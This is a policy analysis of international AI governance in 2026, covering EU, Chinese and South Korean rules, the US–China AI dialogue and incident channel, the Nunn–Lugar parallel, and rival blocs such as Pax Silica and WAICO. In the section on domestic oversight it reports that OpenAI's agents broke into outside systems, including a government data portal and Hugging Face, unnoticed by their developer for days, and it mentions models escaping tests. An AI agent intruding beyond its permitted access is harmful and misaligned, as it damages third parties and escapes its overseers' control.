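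Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, since it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If a court disagrees with the official, the EU will be able to regulate a finished model but not the experiments that came before it.

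An EU ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, and national authorities share enforcement with the AI Office. On the same day, the Commission used a different law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

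### China

China also has strict, binding rules, but their main purpose is to control information, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Rules from August 2023 restrict what chatbots may produce, including content about the "subversion of state power". Companies must pass a security assessment before launching a service that could influence public opinion. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc siết AI, xử lý hơn 5,6 triệu nội dung*.

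In July 2026 China added rules for AI services that imitate human interaction. According to a BBC report relayed by Iran's state broadcaster, chatbots must not make users emotionally dependent on them, children under 14 need a parent's consent, and nobody under 18 may have an intimate relationship with an AI. Companies face fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about £22,000) and public criticism by the government.

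The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces most of this through its provincial offices. On 2 September it announced that a campaign against the misuse of AI had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Its statement, published by Xinhua as *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), lists warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure as penalties for services that refused to make changes. In November it reported action against another 3,961 accounts for using AI to impersonate public figures, according to ITHome's *网信部门整治 AI 假冒公众人物* (2026).

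These are the regulator's own figures, and they mostly count posts and users, not how often it has applied the July rules. But the regulator also credits the companies behind chatbots such as Doubao and Qwen with stricter checks on training data and outputs, and phone makers with retesting the apps in their stores. This is good evidence that China can control what AI services show the public, but weaker evidence that the same officials could stop a developer from training a model that helps with cyberattacks.

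### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI in ten areas, including nuclear plants, hiring, lending and the assessment of schoolchildren. Companies decide for themselves whether a system counts as high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If it does, they must manage its risks, be able to explain its results and protect its users. According to *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), these duties already apply, but the government has suspended investigations and fines for at least a year.

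The fine will be small once the government starts imposing it. Edaily's *“AI 사고, 과태료 3000만원이 문제가 아니다”…집단소송 대비해야* (2026) puts it at 30 million won, about $22,000, and reports that companies should worry more about class actions. For now the government mostly gives advice. Its support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, 212 of them about transparency duties (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*).

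Some of the confusion is about who has to comply. At a seminar in November, a lawyer pointed out that a bank that builds its own AI to assess borrowers could escape the Act by claiming that it provides loans, not AI (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Low spending is another weakness. Only two of the government's 533 AI projects this year directly address harms, and they receive about 0.01 percent of its AI budget, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth*.

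South Korea has so far written rules but hardly enforced them. China monitors and enforces its rules for online content, and the EU has strong powers over frontier developers but has barely used them.

### When strong rules do not match

All three regimes require labels on AI-generated content, so a company that sells in all three markets may need three labelling systems. South Korea and the EU also set different thresholds for extra safety duties on very large models. South Korea's duties start at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes serious risk. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's extra duties but not South Korea's.

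Rules on political content are harder to reconcile. A chatbot that satisfies Chinese censors would withhold information that Europeans are free to read, so a company serving both markets would need two versions.

An Amazon Web Services (AWS) policy chief argued in October that these differences often cost companies more than any one country's rules, because they have to rebuild the same service for each market. He proposed common technical standards so that one regulator would accept work done for another (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS sells cloud services across borders and would benefit from uniform rules, but his point about repeated work is plausible.

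Repeated testing can catch flaws that a single test would miss. Suppose three regulators test the same model, and each has an independent 60 percent chance of finding a dangerous flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is 94 percent. But if they keep their results secret, each country still has only a 60 percent chance of being warned, the same as if its own regulator had run the only test.

Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* points out that most frontier AI development takes place outside the EU, but this was true before the AI Act, so the Act can't be the cause. Moving a laboratory would do little to avoid the Act, which covers models sold in the EU wherever developers train them. Leaving the European market would avoid it, and CFG notes that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services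 from whole regions. Governments may soften their rules in response to such threats, so competition between countries could affect regulation even if no developer relocates. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese officials had relaxed some AI rules by 2024 for fear of harming industry.

### Whether one market's rules spread

Strong rules in one place can partly make up for a lack of international coordination. A company that has to meet strict rules in a large market may follow them everywhere, because one product is cheaper to maintain than several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect.

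If applying an EU rule worldwide would cost a developer €20 million a year and a separate European version would cost €30 million, the developer will follow the rule everywhere. If the separate version would cost only €5 million, the developer will sell the unregulated product in the rest of the world. EU rules should therefore spread abroad more when they cover how developers train and test a model, which they do once, than when they cover a chatbot's answers, which developers can vary by the user's location.

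There is some evidence of this in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in California, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. Users elsewhere probably benefit when a developer tests a model more carefully for Europe. But both companies had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so the code may partly describe what they were already doing.

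Evidence that governments copy the EU is mixed. South Korea's list of high-impact uses closely resembles the EU's high-risk list, but its law bans nothing outright and its fines are far smaller. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that South Korean companies expect EU enforcement to matter mainly when they sell abroad. Their compliance with EU rules in Europe would count as the Brussels effect only if they also changed what they sell at home.

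American pressure could weaken the effect by weakening the EU's own rules. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could increase the tension. Leicht thinks American pressure has already had some success in holding back the AI Act (*The Early Death of International AI Governance*). The delay to the Act's duties for high-risk systems fits that view, but European companies had also asked for a delay.

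### One model, three countries

The Brussels effect also depends on a developer wanting to sell in the strict market. Suppose a company trains a model in country A. Country B finds that the model can help people attack computer networks, and bans it. The company's partner in country C then releases the model with open weights, which is legal there, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

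Country A had the best chance to prevent this. It could have required tests during training, protected the file against theft and demanded a licence before the company sent it abroad. Once the partner in C has published the file, A can punish the company but cannot retrieve the copies.

Country B can fine the company and order app stores and cloud providers to drop the model, much as Chinese regulators rely on phone makers to screen apps. This will cut off most ordinary users, but a determined resident can still download a copy, and an attacker abroad can use the model without B's permission. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. The ban may therefore deprive B's law-abiding companies of the model while attackers keep using it.

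Suppose 20 people in the world are able and willing to use the model against B, and each has a 5 percent chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one successful attack is 64 percent. If ten of them live in B and the ban stops all ten, the chance falls only to 40 percent. If they all live abroad, the ban makes no difference. An agreement that kept the file off the internet could have stopped all 20, at least until another developer released a similar model.

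| Risk to people in B | What B's own rules can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair hiring or lending | A lot | The employer or bank is in B, where inspectors can check its decisions. |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | A lot for popular apps, little for private copies | Most people use services that B's regulator can reach. |
| Fraud and fake videos | Something | Platforms in B can remove them, but the people who make them may be abroad. |
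| Cyberattacks with a downloaded copy | Little | One capable attacker anywhere is enough. |
| A model that escapes from a test in A | Little beforehand | B can usually investigate only after the damage. |
| Military use by another state | Nothing | B's laws do not bind foreign armed forces. |

National AI laws often exempt military use. South Korea's law excludes defence and national security, and the government plans separate legislation for them, according to Segye Ilbo's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*.

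### What the midpoint hides

World B controls unfair lending well but has almost no control over attacks from abroad. A composite axis would probably place it near the middle, and readers would wrongly expect moderate control of every risk.

Placing this scenario at the midpoint of a single governance axis also suggests the wrong remedy. Where regulators and international agreements are both mediocre, hiring more inspectors should help with most problems. In this scenario, ten times as many staff at the EU's AI Office would improve the checks on models sold in Europe but would do nothing about model weights published in country C. A narrow agreement on when developers may release open weights would help more, because countries A and B already have regulators who could enforce it.

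Rivalry partly determines whether such an agreement is possible. If A, B and C are on good terms, they might only need to share test results and align their standards. If A and B are rivals, B may suspect that A allowed the release in C on purpose, and neither will want to tell the other which of its own networks the model can break into.

A planner who tracks a single governance score could miss conditions getting worse in this scenario. If the EU issues its first large fine in the same year that governments stop warning each other about dangerous models, the two changes may cancel out and leave the score at the midpoint. European consumers would be better protected from the companies that sell to them, but everyone would be more exposed to risks from the next openly released model.

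## Cooperating great powers with weak control at home

The agreement on open weights suggested in the previous section relied on capable national regulators, but governments can make agreements without them. In this mixed future, the United States and China agree on warnings or limits for AI, but neither controls the developers in its own territory. International coordination is high, domestic regulatory capacity is low, and rivalry can be either.

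A government may be unable or unwilling to control its developers. Other countries can supply missing equipment and training, but they can do little if the government does not want to regulate.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials thought the talks would also teach Washington about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

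US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, days before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Bessent called the meeting, which also covered trade, "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The Chinese side called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

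*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's account of the summit. The White House said the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and would hold the next exchange by November. The Chinese State Council said they had agreed to establish an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November. Both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, but the Chinese text included no such statement.

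Neither statement defined "incident". An investment fund's founder asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will staff each end of the line. By mid-November officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

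People on the Chinese side appear to have wanted more detail. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, quoted someone involved in the negotiations as saying that time was short in September and the specifics would have to wait until November. The account suggested agreeing on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what should happen to a side that fails to do so. Bessent's stated aims were more modest. He wanted to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

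### Whether the November exchange took place

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xi called more generally for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

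Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits on AI. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*).

The promised exchange took place on time if the leaders' conversation counts. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two governments had scheduled a separate session of the dialogue for 27 November, but by early December neither appeared to have published an account of it.

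Chinese officials were quicker to publicise trade meetings held the same month. The commerce ministry announced that a new US–China Board of Trade had met on 13 November (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). It also reported on a two-day meeting of the board's agriculture group the day after the meeting ended, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The silence about the AI session is weak evidence that the governments postponed it, since they might have kept it private.

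### Oversight of developers at home

At the same Shenzhen gathering, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reports. He added that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. The accord on internal controls that he and several AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary.

Some influential people in China also oppose a slowdown. Gao Wen, a member of a national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that development matters above all else, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He thought restrictions should apply to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, not to AI development in general. Gao is an adviser, so his view is not necessarily government policy.

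The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how little a government may know about what its developers' systems are doing. The agents entered sites including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times. Agents also attacked the AI company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI later reported that it had not realised until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A government that relied on OpenAI for a warning would have received it at least a week after the attack ended.

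A similar break-in at a Chinese power company could look like an American attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not deliberate. If American officials cannot check what happened at the developer, they can offer Beijing little more than the developer's word.

### How closely 2026 fits the pattern

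The events of 2026 fit this scenario's weak domestic control more closely than its great-power cooperation. So far the United States and China have agreed only to talk and to warn each other, though Bessent also reports an understanding on military AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding.

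The two countries' military contacts are more developed. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). An AI channel with named staff, regular meetings and a definition of the incidents it covers would be clear evidence of coordination, even without a treaty.

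Rivalry also remained intense. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but he also thought that Trump's confidence in America's lead made him more willing to allow talks. For now, the situation is closer to the "weak and racing" end of the composite axis than to this mixed future. A working incident channel could move it toward the mixed future while domestic rules stayed weak.

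### The Nunn–Lugar programme

The closest historical parallel began in 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. It had about 30,000 nuclear weapons, most of them in Russia but thousands in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Moscow could no longer reliably pay the people who guarded them, and Washington feared that weapons or materials would reach terrorists or hostile states.

Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its own budget on the problem. The money helped the successor states transport, store and dismantle weapons. American contractors supplied secure railway cars and equipment for cutting up missiles and submarines. A related programme at the US Department of Energy paid for fences, radiation detectors and better record-keeping at sites with nuclear material.

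Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all their nuclear warheads by the end of 1996. By 2013 the Nunn–Lugar programme had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles. These figures show how much work was done, but they overstate the programme's effect, because arms control treaties already required Russia to retire many of these weapons. The number of thefts the programme prevented might be a better measure of success, but nobody knows that number.

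Progress on nuclear material was slower. In 2001, US government auditors found that protection had improved, even partly, for only about a third of the roughly 600 tonnes of weapons-usable material at risk. Russian officials kept Americans out of many sensitive buildings and never let them into Russia's main military biology laboratories.

Washington also spent about $100 million on a plant to dispose of liquid rocket fuel, then learned that Russia had used the fuel for space launches. It spent a similar sum preparing a plant to destroy solid-fuel rocket motors, but the two countries abandoned that project after the Russian side failed to obtain the land from local authorities. The second case was involuntary defection (a government's failure to keep a promise it wants to keep), since Moscow had already agreed to the project.

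Russia announced in 2012 that it would not renew the programme's main agreement, which expired the following year. Some work on nuclear security continued under a narrower arrangement, but Russia ended most of it after 2014, the year it annexed Crimea. By then it could afford its own guards and no longer wanted to be treated as an aid recipient. Coordination was strongest when the Russian state was weakest, and it declined as Russia's capacity recovered and rivalry grew. Planners using a composite axis would expect capacity and coordination to fall together.

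The parallel with AI is limited because private companies own most frontier models, whereas the Russian state owned its weapons even when it could not guard them. The United States also had the money and expertise that Russia lacked. Chatham House argues that governments lack the computing resources, technical expertise and legal authority to evaluate frontier models independently. It says major laboratories spend more in a week than the £100 million that Britain committed to its AI Safety Institute over two years. If the US and Chinese governments both lack capable inspectors, neither can train inspectors for the other.

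### Why the promises fail

Each promise between governments requires something different at home.

| Promise to the other government | What a government needs to keep it |
|---|---|
| Keep humans in charge of major military operations | Control over its own armed forces |
| Exchange methods for testing models | Staff who understand the tests, and companies willing to share them |
| Warn of serious AI incidents | Developers who notice incidents and report them quickly |
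| Limit the computing power used in training | A legal power to stop developers, and inspectors to check on them |

Governments already command their armed forces, so the military promise does not depend on a new regulator. This may be one reason the leaders reached an understanding on it so quickly. The other promises depend on private companies.

A hotline between governments can fail to deliver a warning because a developer doesn't notice an incident or doesn't report it to its own government. Suppose a developer has a 70 percent chance of noticing within a day that its agents have broken into an outside system. If it notices, it has a 60 percent chance of promptly telling its government, which then has a 90 percent chance of passing on the warning in time. The other country receives a timely warning in 38 percent of cases. A perfect hotline would raise that to 42 percent. A domestic law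 that made developers 95 percent likely to promptly report the incidents they notice would raise it to 60 percent without any change to the hotline.

Verification between governments can also miss private actors. In 1992 an engineer at a nuclear plant near Moscow stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. He took a little at a time, so the missing material stayed within the plant's normal allowance for losses, and police caught him by chance. American inspectors counting Russian missiles under an arms control treaty would not have detected the theft. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo, though the strain was harmless. Japan had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention for more than ten years, and its government was not violating it.

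A rival's satellites might confirm that a data centre exists without showing which customer is training a model inside. Chatham House says China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. A domestic inspector might therefore be the only official who could examine them. Without one, the other country cannot tell whether the government or a company decided to break an agreement, and it may retaliate against a government that knew nothing about the violation.

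Companies could also influence when a limit ends. Finke expects firms with a financial stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing a limit, whether or not the underlying risk has fallen. A government without its own testers would have to judge the evidence these firms provide.

Even a government with strong agencies can promise more than it can deliver. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. The United States started building a plant to turn its share into reactor fuel, but abandoned the project in 2018 after costs rose several-fold. Russia had suspended the agreement in 2016, partly because the United States wanted to switch to a different disposal method.

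### Whether cooperation would build capacity

This mixed future might not last, because two governments that cooperated seriously on AI might soon develop the domestic capacity they lacked. Nunn–Lugar partly supports this objection, because it left Russia with better guards, equipment and records. Some treaties also require domestic controls. Non-nuclear states that accept full inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty must set up national systems to account for their nuclear material, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must pass laws that apply its bans to private citizens.

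The incident channel might have a similar effect on AI regulation. To use it properly, governments would need to know which incidents developers must report and who would check the reports. Abiri (2026) suggests in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Gong Ke, another Chinese AI expert quoted by DonanımHaber, favours mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Both ideas would turn a diplomatic agreement into duties for companies.

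But capacity usually takes years to build. Nunn–Lugar had been running for almost ten years when the American audit found improved protection for only a third of Russia's material at risk. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and two decades later roughly four in ten of its members still lacked laws covering all its basic requirements. Many of those countries had no chemical weapons and little reason to hurry, so the United States and China could probably act faster on AI if they wanted to.

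Cooperation is less likely to build regulatory capacity when a government is unwilling to regulate. Russia accepted American equipment because it too wanted to prevent thefts. An administration that regards AI rules as a threat to its lead might keep the incident channel open but refuse to make developers report incidents. A planner working to 2030 could therefore face this mixed future for the whole period, even if cooperation would eventually produce capable regulators.

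## Allied blocs and universal agreements

A country can coordinate more closely with its allies while drifting further from its rivals. In 2026 the United States expanded a coalition to secure supplies of AI chips and minerals, and China founded its own AI organisation. Both are examples of bloc coordination, in which a limited group of states, usually allies, adopts common rules. Universal coordination means common rules that are open to all states and cover the rival great powers.

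An average coordination score can hide the difference between allied blocs and universal agreements. Suppose ten countries form two rival blocs of five, making 20 pairs within blocs and 25 between them. Every pair starts with a score of 0.3 out of 1. If scores rise to 0.8 within blocs and fall to 0.1 between them, the average rises from 0.3 to 0.41. A planner tracking only the average would see progress, even though coordination between the blocs had fallen by two-thirds.

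### Who belongs to what

The table shows the main arrangements as of December 2026, apart from the bilateral US–China dialogue.

| Arrangement | Members | Binding force | Main purpose | Includes both the US and China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | 21 signatories, including the US, Japan and the EU | Binding once it takes effect | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | No, only the US |
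| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7 countries and the EU, with a wider group of supporters | Voluntary | A code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | No, only the US |
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Ten founding members, including the US, the EU, Singapore and Kenya | None | Shared methods for testing models | No, only the US |
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August | Non-binding | Secure supply chains for chips, minerals and AI | No, only the US |
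| AI summits | Vary with the host | Non-binding declarations | Set a common agenda | Yes, though the US refused to sign the 2025 declaration |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | None | Assess the evidence and discuss policy | Yes, though the US voted against the panel's appointment |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding countries by November | A treaty creates the body, but its stated aims are general | Technical cooperation and global governance | No, only China |

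Only the summits and the UN bodies include both powers, and neither can impose rules on them. The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence would bind its parties but has not taken effect. In late October, the Dutch government's treaty database showed that only the EU had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to Eunews. The EU is not a member state, so it does not count towards the three. Even if the other four ratifications arrive in December, the convention will not take effect until April 2027 because of a waiting period.

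The parties to the convention will also have different obligations. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply its principles to private companies, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". China did not help draft the convention and could join only by invitation, which would require the parties' unanimous consent.

Pax Silica has grown much faster. Seven countries launched it in December 2025 and 25 signatories had joined by the following August, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank. Another 2026 text, the AI Opportunity Statement, has 35 signatories. On 15 November ten Pax Silica members signed a more detailed San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies together and to set up working groups, with five proposed topics.

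The groups shrink from 35 to 25 to 10 as the commitments become more specific. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) describes coalitions as growing outward from a core in concentric circles, but the United States has also built a smaller circle inside a larger one. Most of the proposed groups deal with supply chains, investment-friendly policy and the adoption of AI. Only the title of the "security and resilience" group suggests work on dangerous models, so close coordination in Pax Silica would not necessarily mean common safety rules.

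WAICO's first 29 members signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. They included Russia, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). None was a G7 or EU country (The Business Times, *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*). The total had reached 38 by November, when China announced that it was the first to ratify the agreement (La Verità, *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*).

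### The case for blocs

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued for a bloc in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei expected more and more countries to join, until the remaining adversaries were better off accepting the same offer than competing.

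His plan depends on leverage. The United States and its allies have some because they make most of the advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Leicht argues that middle powers will avoid offending Washington for fear of losing access to American chips and models. But China also has leverage, through its near-monopolies in some of the critical minerals that the chip industry needs.

The physicist Max Tegmark replied to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that nobody knows how to control AI that is smarter than people, so a coalition that won the race would not control what it had built. He preferred that the United States and China each adopt national safety standards out of self-interest, then press other countries to do the same. He would thus begin the path to a universal agreement with domestic regulation, rather than with Amodei's alliance and its lead over rivals.

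Allies also find it easier to trust each other with sensitive information. Kerry and colleagues expect like-minded allies to cooperate most deeply on AI, while broader bodies have less common ground. But in June 2026 the United States cut off all foreign countries, including allies, from Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). A bloc that offers access to AI in return for loyalty is less attractive if its leader can withdraw that access from everyone. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration on behalf of the EU that same month.

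The evidence that blocs act faster is mixed. Pax Silica added 18 signatories in eight months, whereas the UN took about 17 months from agreeing on a scientific panel to appointing its experts. But Pax Silica is non-binding, which makes it easier to sign. The Council of Europe convention opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories have been slow to ratify it, even though most are on friendly terms with each other.

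### The case for universal agreement

A bloc's rules do not apply to developers outside it, but a strict bloc rule can still reduce total risk more than a looser universal one. Suppose the bloc's members carry out 80 percent of the world's risky AI development, and a strict rule cuts the risk from that work by 60 percent. Total risk falls by 48 percent if outsiders do nothing in response, compared with 30 percent under a universal rule that cuts the risk from every developer by 30 percent.

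Outsiders can undo part of the bloc's gain. If they expand risky development enough to replace a share *L* of the reduction, the strict rule cuts total risk by only 48(1 − *L*) percent. The looser universal rule cuts risk more once *L* exceeds 37.5 percent. This can happen without developers relocating, since a rival's companies could take customers that the bloc's companies turn away.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has made a different argument for universal membership. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him saying at WAICO's launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table" because AI will affect all of humanity. He has also supported an international agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kerry and colleagues oppose such a central body because they think a network of overlapping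 institutions can adapt more quickly and keep working if one of them fails.

But they make an exception for military AI, where they see no prospect of broad consensus unless the United States and China agree first. A bloc that included only one of the two could not settle that issue, however well its members cooperated.

Blocs can also provoke rivals. The Carnegie Endowment warns that countries dissatisfied with one institution may create another to undermine it, which makes wider cooperation harder. It therefore considers Britain prudent to have invited China to the first AI summit, in 2023. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping criticised "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which The Business Times reads as a rebuke of American policy. His criticism does not prove that American restrictions led China to set up WAICO, since China would also gain influence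 by leading its own organisation.

Leicht doubts that governments can negotiate a universal agreement before a crisis, because verification could expose the great powers' secrets and treaties take years, by which time leaders may be worried about a different danger. He expects narrow agreements to follow crises, and cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the powers negotiated only once Britain could no longer afford the naval race. His argument is stronger against a broad treaty limiting frontier developers than against the UN panel, which can assess evidence without inspecting laboratories.

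Leicht also expected a Chinese-led initiative without American backing to fail. WAICO had 38 founding members by November and has held its first meeting, in Beijing, so it has done better than he expected at attracting countries. Whether it can change how anyone develops or uses AI remains unclear.

### Proposals by middle powers

Countries without leading AI companies have proposed both smaller coalitions and wider agreements. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between the great powers and the largest cloud companies. Such a coalition would be a bloc, but one meant to reduce dependence on both the United States and China.

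In November the European Parliament called for an international AI agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that the resolution passed by 405 votes to 133. The Parliament cannot negotiate such an agreement. Nearly every country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it recognises only five as nuclear-armed states and requires the rest to give up nuclear weapons. An AI version could be universal and still leave frontier AI to the United States and China, which would be awkward for middle powers.

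Kazakhstan's AI minister signed the American-led Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in June, and three weeks later the country became a founding member of the Chinese-led WAICO. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that Kazakhstan needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules. By late October it was still the only Pax Silica signatory that also belonged to WAICO.

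Washington may soon stop allowing partners to combine Pax Silica with a competing initiative. In August Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to partners that ruled this out, according to The Straits Times' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. Reuters could not establish when officials would send the letter or whether they might change it first.

Leicht thinks middle powers have too little leverage and expertise to lead an agreement, and that the great powers might see a proposal from them as an attempt to catch up. But he thinks they could help broker one, and names Switzerland, Germany, Qatar and India as countries with experience in brokering. By June 2026, however, Germany, Qatar and India were in Pax Silica, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). If membership becomes a test of loyalty, Beijing will have less reason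 to accept them as neutral.

### Three paths from a bloc

A simple model shows how a bloc might grow and where it might stop. Suppose a newcomer gains one unit of benefit for every existing member, through access to markets, chips or models. Four outsiders would lose 5, 7, 8 and 9 units by complying with the bloc's rules, and a fifth, the rival great power, would lose 15.

**The bloc becomes universal.** With six members, the bloc is worth 6 to a newcomer, so the country with a cost of 5 joins. That raises the bloc's worth to 7, so the next country joins, followed by two more. Ten members are still too few to attract the rival, but it joins if the bloc lowers the rival's cost to 10 or adds 5 in other benefits. A bloc that began with only four members would not have grown.

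The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, grew in roughly this way. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it in September 1987. The parties restricted trade in the chemicals with outsiders, and in 1990 agreed on a fund to help poorer countries comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified it. Expanding an AI agreement this way would be harder, because the ozone-destroying chemicals had substitutes and no government expected those chemicals to decide a contest between great powers.

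**Two rival blocs become exclusive.** Suppose the rival founds its own bloc and wins over the country with a cost of 8. The American-led bloc then stops at eight members, so the country with a cost of 9 also stays out. Losing one country can therefore stop a bloc's growth, which gives both leaders a reason to demand exclusive membership. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to communist countries through a body called CoCom, which lasted from 1949 to 1994. Russia joined CoCom's successor only after the Cold War had ended.

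The draft State Department letter points towards this path. China's public position is more open. Its ambassador invited the United States to join WAICO in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Beijing risked little by making the offer, as Washington was unlikely to accept. WAICO's meetings may make it less attractive to American allies. At the first one, an Iranian official blamed American and Israeli military AI for the deaths of 168 students (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

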